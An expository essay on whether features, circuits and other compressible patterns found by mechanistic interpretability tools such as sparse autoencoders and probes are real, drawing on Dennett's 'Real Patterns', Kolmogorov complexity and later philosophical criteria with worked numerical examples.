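# Are compressible large-scale patterns inside neural networks real features?

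## What a pattern inside a network is, and what it would mean for it to be real

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come out right. The result is a list of millions or billions of numbers with no explanation of what each one does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how such a network gets from input to output. Researchers in this field usually describe patterns in the network rather than explain it number by number. Examples include a "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge, a circle on which the days of the week sit in order, a circuit that identifies who received a drink in a sentence,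 and an algorithm for addition. Each description is far shorter than what it describes.

Do the features, circles and circuits exist in the network, or are they a convenient way for people to describe it? Philosophers have long asked the same question about temperatures, species and beliefs. Neural networks are an unusually clean case because anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every number in it.

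### Two levels of description

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards and serves the field as a laboratory animal. It has about 124 million weights, the numbers fixed in training. When it reads a text it holds 768 further numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each of its twelve layers updates them. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is the layer's activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as a running sum:

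$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum that includes this information. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then transforms $h'_\ell$ at each token separately. Weights and activations together make up the micro level.

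A macro level is any coarser description of these numbers. It needs a coarse-graining, a rule that maps many micro-level states to one macro-level state. For example, "the current token is a day of the week" is a macro-level state, and a vast number of lists of 768 numbers map to it.

The simplest large-scale pattern is a direction. An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed arrow in that space. Multiplying the activation by the arrow, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a single number that measures how far the activation extends along the arrow. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, and this number is the strength of the concept. The hypothesis holds often enough to be useful, though whether it seems to hold can depend on which concepts researchers look for. *Mechanistic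 Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked in its activations for "black piece here" and "white piece here", and concluded that the model did not store the board along directions. Others then looked for "my piece" and "the opponent's piece", and found that simple directions were enough to represent the board.

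Some structure needs more than one direction. A subspace is a plane or other flat region of several dimensions, and the points inside it may form a curve. Bereska and Gavves describe language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, as do the months, and which use the circle to compute what day falls a given number of days after another. A circuit is larger. It is a subgraph of the whole computation, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The largest patterns are whole algorithms. A small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learned to add by means of a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves. According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open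 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers call the basic units of such descriptions features, but they disagree about what a feature is. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) finds four uses of the word in current work: a single neuron (one entry in the activation list), a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the word sometimes refers to something inside the network and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a text. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

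Other definitions try to settle which candidates count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Bereska and Gavves prefer irreducibility as the criterion, so that a feature is whatever does not break down into simpler independent factors. Elhage and colleagues shared this intuition, observing that "cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture.

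These definitions can give different results for the same network. In an example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, two features, say cat and car, are each stored on their own neuron. If the features' directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both. A researcher who counts neurons now finds two units that mix the features, while one who counts directions finds the same two separate features, still at right angles and with no information lost.

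Researchers can also disagree about whether the network must use a direction for it to count as a feature. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict its concept and be causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Suppose a direction tracks whether a word is a noun, but nothing later in the network relies on it. Joshi and colleagues would count it as a feature, but Barez and colleagues would not. Sharkey and colleagues concede that satisfying formal definitions remain elusive, but add that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. The safest use of "feature" is for a unit of macro-level description that someone proposes the network represents or uses.

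### Superposition

A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks avoid this limit by letting directions overlap, an arrangement they called superposition. Overlap causes interference, because reading one feature picks up traces of others. If most features are absent most of the time, the interference is rare, and a nonlinear step can remove much of it.

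Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each either 0 or 1, and each is 1 with a small probability $p$, independently of the other. The network has one number in which to store both, and it stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. To read them back, take a positive $h$ as a sign of the first feature and a negative $h$ as a sign of the second. This fails only when both are present, since then $h = 0$ and both appear absent, and that happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that the readout recovers is

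$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 99% when $p$ is 0.01. A purely linear readout never gets beyond 50%, however rare the features are. So a researcher who tries only linear readouts on this network may conclude that the features are missing when another readout would recover them almost perfectly.

Three features can fit into a plane as arrows 120 degrees apart. When only one is present, the readout is exact. When all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no readout could distinguish the two inputs.

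Geometry allows networks to represent features in superposition, but it is less settled whether large language models do so. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, because neurons that respond to unrelated things can arise even when a network has enough dimensions, and the usual method for finding superposed features returns interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

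### Sparse autoencoders, probes and interventions

That usual method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a long list of strengths $f_i(x)$, setting negative values to zero. Its decoder holds one direction $d_i$ for each strength and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $b$ is a constant offset. The set of directions is the dictionary, and an entry in it is a latent, a word that many researchers prefer to "feature" because it leaves open what the SAE has found. Training adjusts encoder and decoder to make this loss small, on average over a great many inputs:

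$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength in use, which pushes most strengths to zero, and the researcher picks $\lambda$ to say how much sparsity is worth in lost accuracy. (The directions must have length one, or the SAE could dodge the penalty with small strengths and long arrows.)

Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 0.1), $\lambda$ is 0.5, the offset is ignored, and the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The three axis directions, with strengths 3, 4 and 0.1, rebuild the activation perfectly, at a loss of 0.5 × 7.1 = 3.55. The slanted direction alone, with strength 5, gives (3, 4, 0). The squared error is then 0.01, the penalty 2.5, and the loss 2.51. Adding the third axis with strength 0.1 would remove the error but raise the loss to 2.55,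 so the SAE achieves a lower loss without it, whether or not the network uses that direction.

Suppose the first number tracks how blue a thing is and the second how square it is. The winning latent stands for "blue square", even though blue and square were both available. It wins because the two shorter sides of a right triangle are together longer than the hypotenuse. If the dictionary has room, the penalty favours a dedicated latent for any pair of features that often occur together.

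Real SAEs are far larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. This simplifies the activations drastically, but leaves out up to 35% of their variance. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

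Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations alone. If the probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that property in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

In an intervention, a researcher changes some internal state of the network during a run and records what happens to the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output switches from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied activations matter to the choice between the two.

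### Two dictionaries for the same activations

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Two researchers train SAEs on its activations. Anna's SAE is small and learns six latents: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. Ben's is larger and learns nine, one for each combination. A blue square activates two of Anna's latents and one of Ben's. If the activation for a coloured shape is just the colour's direction plus the shape's, both dictionaries can rebuild every activation, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Counting bits does not help much, because if all combinations are equally common, naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes exactly as many bits as naming one of nine combinations. Both dictionaries are also useful, since Anna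 can find everything blue with a single latent and Ben can find blue squares with one.

The example is idealised, but real dictionaries behave similarly. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of several sizes on GPT-2 Small. They also trained further SAEs on the dictionaries themselves and found that many latents broke down into simpler ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". But some differences between dictionaries were more than redescriptions. Some latents in the larger dictionaries improved the smaller ones when added to them, so the smaller ones had lacked that information. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and leave open whether any canonical set of units exists.

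What, then, should one say about Anna and Ben?

Perhaps one of them is right. On this view the network has its own units, and the job is to find them, or, in the phrase Sharkey and colleagues borrow from Plato, to carve it at its joints. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, Anna has found the network's units and Ben's latents are artefacts of the sparsity penalty. This view gives research a definite target. But the latents depend on dictionary size, and SAEs can disagree when only their random starting point differs. Anyone who holds this view has to treat both problems as faults in the method that a better one would fix.

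Both dictionaries could also be right. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is One True Decomposition. Biologists study both a neuron's firing and the ion channels that produce it, without supposing that only one of them is real. Different parts of a network might also use the same activations differently, with one later component responding to anything blue and another only to blue squares. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a verbatim listing, and this criterion would seem to admit both dictionaries. The worry is that it would also admit every other dictionary that compresses the activations, which would leave the word "real" with little meaning.

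The remaining possibility is that both dictionaries are merely convenient. Joshi and colleagues distinguish ontological faithfulness, which means describing what is really there, from instrumental adequacy, which means serving a purpose such as prediction or control. They argue that much interpretability research claims faithfulness but demonstrates only adequacy. Anna's and Ben's latents might then be like Cartesian and polar coordinates, which label the same points in different ways without either being a discovery about the plane. This answer is cautious, but it doesn't explain why a description would keep working on inputs nobody used to build it. Such a description presumably captures something real about the network.

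### In the activations, or used by the network

"Real" is ambiguous here, and the ambiguity matters for nearly all the evidence. A pattern can be present in the activations, and not an artifact of the method used to find it, without the network using it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information a representation contains from the information that later computations use, and note that neuroscientists had to learn the same distinction. Brain scans show visual categories across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see.

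Joshi and colleagues describe how a linear probe can read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, with more than 97% accuracy. When researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT's performance at its own task of predicting words barely changed. This doesn't rule out that BERT relies heavily on what the probe found, because later components can partly make up for damage, as Hu and colleagues point out, but it gives that idea little support.

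More recent work finds the same gap with finer tools. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used an SAE to break a language model's activations into latents, and ranked them both by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Disturbing the latents that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while disturbing latents that ranked high on both measures changed both. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the parts of the activation that belong to the objects, yet replacing those parts flipped the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from the same parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

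Shi and colleagues set out a scale of six claims about a feature, running from "the information is there" to "this is how the network works." The first is that some readout does better than one that ignores the activations, the second that a readout of a stated kind recovers the feature accurately, and the third that the feature's direction itself can be recovered. The fourth is that the activation can be replaced with its reconstruction without disrupting the network, the fifth that acting on the feature through the claimed pathway changes behaviour, and the sixth that the account predicts the results of experiments that nobody used in building it. The claims are not strictly ordered. For instance, a readout can succeed even when the data do not determine which directions produced the activations.

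SAEs and probes use only activations, so on their own they provide evidence about the lower part of the scale. The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model, and warns that methods which decompose activations in isolation will tend to find the former. For example, if the training pictures of coloured shapes include a great many blue squares, the activations will contain a real cluster for them, and a large enough SAE will find it. But whether any later layer responds to the combination itself, and not just to blue and to square separately, depends on that layer's weights, which Ben's SAE did not use.

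## Philosophical arguments that compression marks a real pattern

Dennett's test began as an argument about beliefs. People predict one another's behaviour, usually correctly, by supposing that others believe and want things, yet nobody has found a belief in a brain the way a surgeon finds a blood vessel. Many philosophers concluded that beliefs must either be things in the head or not exist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position in between and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously. They have no such reason to care about another of Dennett's examples, the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he ever lost, although it is equally well defined. Dennett used the idea of a pattern to explain the difference.

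### Six frames of 900 dots

The argument starts from six small pictures, or frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six. It fills each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, so that each frame has five black bars. Random noise then corrupts some of the dots, and only the amount of noise differs between frames. Frame D is almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, but the bars are still visible. Frame F looks like pure speckle.

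To ask whether the bars are really there, Dennett imagines sending a frame to someone else. The sender can always list each dot as black or white, which takes one bit per dot and 900 bits in all. This verbatim listing, the bit map, works equally well for any frame, patterned or not. Frame D can also be sent in a shorter message that describes the dots as ten black, ten white and so on, and then lists the exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing shorter than a verbatim listing will reproduce it. Dennett draws on this definition to argue that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find it.

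Under that last clause, a pattern can be real even if nobody notices it. Suppose someone divides frame B into groups of four dots and writes each group as a single symbol. The bars are ten dots wide, so they don't line up with the groups, and the result looks like gibberish. The pattern is still there because the data are the same. Creatures with other senses might see at a glance patterns that people never notice.

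Dennett argues that transmitting just the letter "F" would be cheating, because a description has to belong to a general system that could transmit any frame. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames, and a system that names them all needs names as long as the bit map.

### What the exceptions cost

Dennett gives no figures for the shorter messages, but we can calculate them. Picking out one dot among 900 takes $\log_2 900$, or about 10 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the sender has to list nine exceptions, which takes about 90 bits. At 10% noise, listing the 90 exceptions takes about 900 bits, as much as the bit map.

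A better code exists, because a list of exceptions also fixes an order that nobody needs. Nine wrong dots can stand in 362,880 different orders, all of which describe the same frame, and dropping the order saves about 18 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the limit for a long series of $n$ independent yes-or-no outcomes in which "yes" has probability $p$. The shortest description takes about $nH(p)$ bits, where

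$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here each outcome is whether a given dot is wrong. The results below exclude the bits needed to state the rule for the bars.

| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to name each wrong dot | Bits with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

At 10% noise, a sender who lists the dots that don't fit the pattern saves no bits and might conclude that the frame has no pattern, even though an ideal code would save more than half. Dennett's wording correctly counts the pattern as real, since it requires only that some shorter description exist. But anyone who measures compression has to use a particular code, and with a poor one they will miss a pattern that is easy to see.

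A code can also compress a frame that has no pattern. Someone who has already seen frame F can design a system in which the single bit 0 stands for F, and a 1 followed by the bit map stands for any other frame. The system is completely general, as Dennett requires, yet F takes one bit and every other frame takes 901. Fixing the code before seeing the frame prevents this. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that any code shortens fewer than one in $2^k$ strings by more than $k$ bits. At 25% noise, the ideal code saves about 170 bits. Even if stating the rule for the bars uses 70 of them, a code chosen in advance has less than one chance in $2^{100}$ of saving more than the remaining 100 on a frame of random dots.

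### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The standard way to avoid hand-picked codes is to use computer programs as the descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity, and so do the first ten thousand bits of π, although they look random.

Programs come in languages, however, and someone could invent a language with a one-symbol command for printing frame F. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal languages (roughly, general-purpose ones) and any string $x$,

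$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

where $C$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. The proof is short. Take the shortest Java program that prints $x$, and put in front of it a program, written in Lisp, that translates Java into Lisp. The combination prints $x$ in Lisp, and it is longer than the Java program only by the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the same result for Java.

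This guarantee is strong for long data. If a pattern saves one bit in ten, the saving grows with the data while $C$ stays the same, so people who started with different languages must eventually agree that the pattern is there. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* defends the measure on these grounds, arguing that it gives an observer-independent meaning to the idea that a string has no patterns.

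The theorem is almost no help with a frame of only 900 dots. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez give a two-line program that only joins two copies of a string, and it takes about 54 bytes, or 432 bits. That is nearly half the size of a frame, and a translator between languages is much longer. For this reason, Grünwald and Vitányi say that a statement about the complexity of one particular string isn't very meaningful. Using a very small reference machine is a partial remedy, because it leaves little room to hide a ready-made frame. Interpretability researchers have far more data to work with. A million tokens of text yield 768 million numbers at a single layer of GPT-2 Small, which is much more data than any translator would take up.

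Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, whichever language the descriptions use. A search may turn up shorter and shorter descriptions, but there is no general way to tell that the latest one is the shortest. A short description therefore proves that there is a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none. Dennett's example is the random-number generator in an ordinary computer, whose output looks patternless although a few lines of code produce all of it. Similarly, if an SAE compresses a network's activations, even counting the bits needed to describe its dictionary, then the activations have a pattern. If the SAE fails to compress them, another method still might.

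### Patterns that predict

The frames are already complete, whereas beliefs are useful because they help people predict what comes next. Dennett's example of a predictive pattern is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone can use this rule to calculate the whole future of the grid.

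Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears every four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. An eater is an arrangement that can destroy a glider and then repair itself. No cell ever moves, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict large parts of the grid without calculating each cell. These predictions can be wrong, because stray debris can break a glider.

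One could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and have it play chess. Dennett cites an estimate of about $10^{13}$ cells for a version that also reproduces itself. An observer who knew the machine was playing chess could predict its next stream of gliders by working out a good move, while one who didn't would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

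A trained network is like the Game of Life in that its micro level can be fully inspected but the useful description is hard to see. But Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, warns that the Game of Life is misleading in other ways. A glider shows up in only one kind of data, the grid itself. Scientists usually accept an object when several independent kinds of measurement point to it, as they accepted atoms once very different ways of counting them gave the same number. By this standard, a feature that appears only when an SAE decomposes activations has the same weakness as a glider, and the case that it is real would be stronger if the weights and the results of interventions also pointed to it. Nefdt and Ladyman, in *The language of real patterns*, raise a related concern about whether language processing by computer and formal linguistics arrive at the same patterns.

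For Dennett, a pattern can be real without a tidy mechanism underneath it. He made a second set of frames by scattering black dots around five centres, with no edges. He then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour. Edges appeared, and the result looked much like the first set, though no step had drawn a bar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett thought the order could instead be the combined effect of many small causes. If he is right, an algorithm can be a real pattern in a network's behaviour even when no part of the network corresponds to its steps, although mechanistic interpretability usually aims to find such parts.

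### Jones and Brown

Dennett next imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the bar pattern and expects a high rate of error. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that the bar pattern is easier to use, allows more bets, and earns Jones just as much money. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. Which one to use depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the bettor can spare.

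*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) makes clear that the user's interests matter at only one point, in deciding how to trade lost detail against accuracy and ease of use. How well a program of a given length describes the data is a mathematical fact. Gładziejewski illustrates the trade with the string 0110111001101110. "Repeat 01 eight times" is a 2-bit model (ignoring the instruction to repeat) that gets ten bits wrong. "Repeat 01101111 twice" is an 8-bit model that gets two bits wrong. If each error adds one bit, the totals are 12 and 10, against 16 for the verbatim string. But one bit per error is too few, because naming one of sixteen positions takes four bits. At four bits per error, the totals become 42 and 16, and neither model saves anything.

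Brown's pattern for the dots refines Jones's, so the two don't conflict. Dennett's more radical claim is that even conflicting patterns can be equally real. Suppose that Jones and Brown each have a theory of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree, but when their predictions differ, each is sometimes right. Dennett holds that if nothing about these successes helps Jones or Brown improve their theories, there is no further fact about which theory describes Ella's real beliefs.

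The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees on one and 0 degrees on the other, and nobody infers that temperature is unreal. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed because a formula converts one scale into the other, so the scales never lead to different predictions, while the two theories of Ella do.

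Dictionaries for a network can be rivals in either sense. In the idealised example of coloured shapes, a conversion like Davidson's is possible because adding the direction for blue to the direction for square gives the direction for blue squares. The larger dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained contained information that the smaller ones lacked, so no formula could turn the smaller into the larger.

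Dennett also describes two people who predict exactly the same behaviour from a machine but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. The same could happen with a network that adds correctly 98% of the time. One researcher might say it carries out addition with occasional slips, and another that it carries out some other procedure perfectly. But they may disagree only because they have looked at too little. Dennett admits that a closer look at Ella's brain just before she acted would favour one of the theories, but replies that this means giving up the level of beliefs for a lower one. That reply is weaker for networks, where the lower level is easy to inspect. The indeterminacy would be convincing there only if it remained after researchers had examined the weights.

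### Projectible and non-redundant patterns

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to keep Dennett's idea without counting too many patterns as real or making a pattern's reality depend on how much noise someone will tolerate. They required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning it supports calculations about cases nobody has observed yet. A rule that only pairs one known input with one known output doesn't qualify. They also required it to be non-redundant, so a pattern is not real if a simpler real pattern supports the same calculations.

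Suñé and Martínez found that Ladyman and Ross's formal definition of a real pattern doesn't exclude redundant patterns. Their argument uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, $K(D|P)$, the length of the shortest program that prints a dataset $D$ when given $P$ as input, not counting the length of $P$ itself. In their simplified version of the definition, $P$ is real if it shortens the description of some dataset $D$ and nothing simpler than $P$ can produce all of $D$ by itself. Redundant patterns get through because $P$ only has to help describe $D$, while a simpler rival has to produce all of $D$ to exclude it.

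The counterexample is a dataset made of three random blocks of 200 megabytes, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, followed by an exact copy of all three. The shortest description of this 1,200-megabyte dataset takes about 600 megabytes. Given $A_1$, describing the dataset takes only 400 more, so $A_1$ is a good candidate for a real pattern. Now let $Q$ be $A_1$ followed by 200 megabytes of random junk. Given $Q$, describing the dataset also takes only 400 more. To exclude $Q$, a rival would have to be simpler than $Q$, which is 400 megabytes long, and still produce the entire dataset, which takes 600. No such rival exists, so $Q$ counts as real even though half of it is junk.

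In the corrected version, a pattern $Q$ is dispensable for a dataset $D$ if there is another pattern $P$ for which

$$K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) \quad\text{and}\quad K(P) < K(Q)$$

Anyone who already has the simpler $P$ gains nothing from $Q$. A pattern is real if it helps to describe at least one dataset for which it is not dispensable. The padded pattern no longer counts as real, because it adds nothing to the simpler $A_1$.

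The correction removes padding, but it doesn't identify natural boundaries in the data. A stretch that runs from the middle of $A_1$ to the middle of $A_2$ passes as easily as $A_1$ does, since nothing shorter carries the same information. The corrected criterion also makes Anna's dictionary dispensable for these data, but not Ben's, although Anna's seemed more economical. If every activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, five of Ben's nine latents determine the other four. For instance, the latent for blue squares equals the one for blue circles plus the one for red squares minus the one for red circles. Anna's six directions don't determine one another like this. Ben's longer list therefore has the lower Kolmogorov complexity, and for anyone who has it, Anna's adds nothing to the description of the activations.

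The verdict changes if the data include a patch of plain blue with no shape. Ben's sums don't determine the direction for blue alone, so Anna's dictionary now adds something. Suñé and Martínez acknowledge a more extreme form of this dependence on the data. Any random string becomes a real pattern in a dataset that consists of that string written out twice. They answer that only genuine datasets from empirical research should count, but leave open what makes a dataset genuine. The question is pressing for neural networks because the researcher chooses the inputs.

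### Counting the cost of interpretation

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse thinks that Dennett's test overlooks how much interpretation data often need before anyone can find a pattern in them. The interpretation may itself produce most of the pattern. In a well-known demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was then a fellow, his criterion in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) is that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. He measures this complexity by the length of the program that would carry out the interpretation.

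Frame F shows why the length of the interpretation has to be counted. Someone could list certain dots in F and say that each stands for the opposite colour. F would then be a perfect set of bars, with the very short description "five bars". But the list of reversed dots takes about 900 bits even with an ideal code, so nothing is saved overall. Similarly, if a researcher needs a large second network as a probe to read a concept out of the first, much of the pattern may belong to the probe. Millhouse's measure is also the length of a program, so it too depends on the choice of language, and the invariance theorem limits that dependence only up to a constant.

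In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse also questions whether simple high-level models are compressed data. Dennett treats them as compressed records of what happens at the lower level, but Millhouse argues that the practice of data scientists undermines this reading. Dennett's own chess example already fits it awkwardly. An observer can use the position on the board to predict the machine's likely next move, but can't work out the state of every cell from the position alone. The position compresses the data that matters for chess and drops the rest, so it is not a shorter version of the bit map in the way that "five bars, with these exceptions" is.

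### McAllister's case that all patterns are real

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no criterion could do what Dennett and the others want. McAllister defines a pattern as an additive part of a dataset. Any dataset $E$ is the sum of a pattern $A$ and a remainder $R_A$:

$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)$$

The remainder is the noise, and every possible $A$ of the right length has a remainder that gives the correct sum.

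Scientists often find several patterns in the same data, and someone studying one pattern treats the others as part of the noise. In McAllister's example, sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of factors such as tides, currents and winds.

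McAllister allows a criterion of reality only if it doesn't presuppose what the world contains and doesn't depend on anyone's choices. He argues that projectibility fails because every pattern reappears in new data at some level of noise, and any cut-off for acceptable noise would be arbitrary. He argues that economy fails because it depends on the noise as well as the pattern. An experimenter could keep the cause of a real pattern in place and alter the other causes until some bogus pattern compressed the data better. He concludes that all patterns are real, because the world produces the whole dataset and so something in the world must produce each part of it. An earlier paper, *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data*, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the world must contain all possible structures.

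This definition is too permissive because it counts any set of numbers as a pattern in the data. Suppose the data are 5, 7 and 6, and someone arbitrarily picks 100, −3 and 42 as the pattern. The remainder is then −95, 10 and −36, and adding it to the pattern gives the data. This works for any choice of numbers, because the remainder is just the data minus those numbers. So even when a pattern and a remainder add up to the data, whatever caused the data need not have caused either of them.

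Information theory can distinguish these cases. Suñé and Martínez use the standard measure of how much a string $P$ reveals about a dataset $D$, which is $K(D) - K(D|P)$, the number of bits that $P$ saves in describing $D$. The saving is practically zero for arbitrary numbers and large for the bulge at the equator. This test assumes nothing about what causes the data, and nobody has to choose its threshold, which is whether $P$ saves any bits at all. The test is imprecise for short data and cannot be computed exactly, but the threshold still exists.

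The same threshold resolves the objection to projectibility. A rule for guessing black or white that is wrong half the time does no better than a coin, and that isn't a matter of convention. Scientists test a pattern on new data to catch patterns tailored to the accidents of the old. McAllister also imagines a final dataset that contains every observation scientists ever make, and correctly points out that the order in which they discovered its patterns couldn't affect which are real. In that dataset, counting the bits needed to describe a pattern would catch the tailored ones, because a tailored pattern takes about as many bits to state as it saves.

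The argument about economy is partly right. If an experimenter arranges causes so that a supposedly bogus pattern compresses the new data, those causes have produced the pattern there, and it is no longer bogus. But noise can hide a real cause. The program that printed frame F contained a rule for bars, yet the frame holds no usable trace of it. Compression therefore tests whether data are evidence for a pattern, but it cannot rule out a structure that left no mark on them. McAllister is also right that no level of noise singles out one pattern in the sea-level data as the real one. The corrected criterion doesn't require a single real pattern, because the bulge at the equator and the rise around Iceland each carry information that the other lacks.

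### What the word "real" adds in physics

Even if compression and prediction can separate some patterns from others, one may still ask what calling those patterns real adds. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a small sealed box of fluid. At one level, it holds about $10^{24}$ atoms, and a full description takes six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. At another level, it holds a continuous fluid, which physicists describe with a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature. The theory of atoms contains only atoms and empty space, with no fluid.

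Wallace rejects the view that the fluid is just a convenient fiction. He argues that the atoms it is made of also rest on deeper physics, and that even the deepest tested theories are approximations to something unknown. Anyone who rejects whatever is not fundamental must therefore reject everything science has ever described. The same argument applies to neural networks. Activations are themselves patterns in the voltages of a computer chip, so a person who denies that features are real merely because they are not at the bottom level should also deny that activations are real.

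On Wallace's version of Dennett's view, a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. He concedes that this leaves a puzzle, because a physicist who uses a pattern and calls it real does nothing different from one who uses it without the label. His solution is to separate the mathematics from the words used to describe it. Under suitable conditions, physicists can derive the equations for fluids from the equations for atoms, and the derived equations describe a system that evolves by its own rules. That much is not pragmatic, but the choice of how to put the equations into a language of objects and properties partly is. For example, one can treat density as basic and calculate mass from it, or the reverse. The equations are the same either way, so no experiment on fluids could settle which is right.

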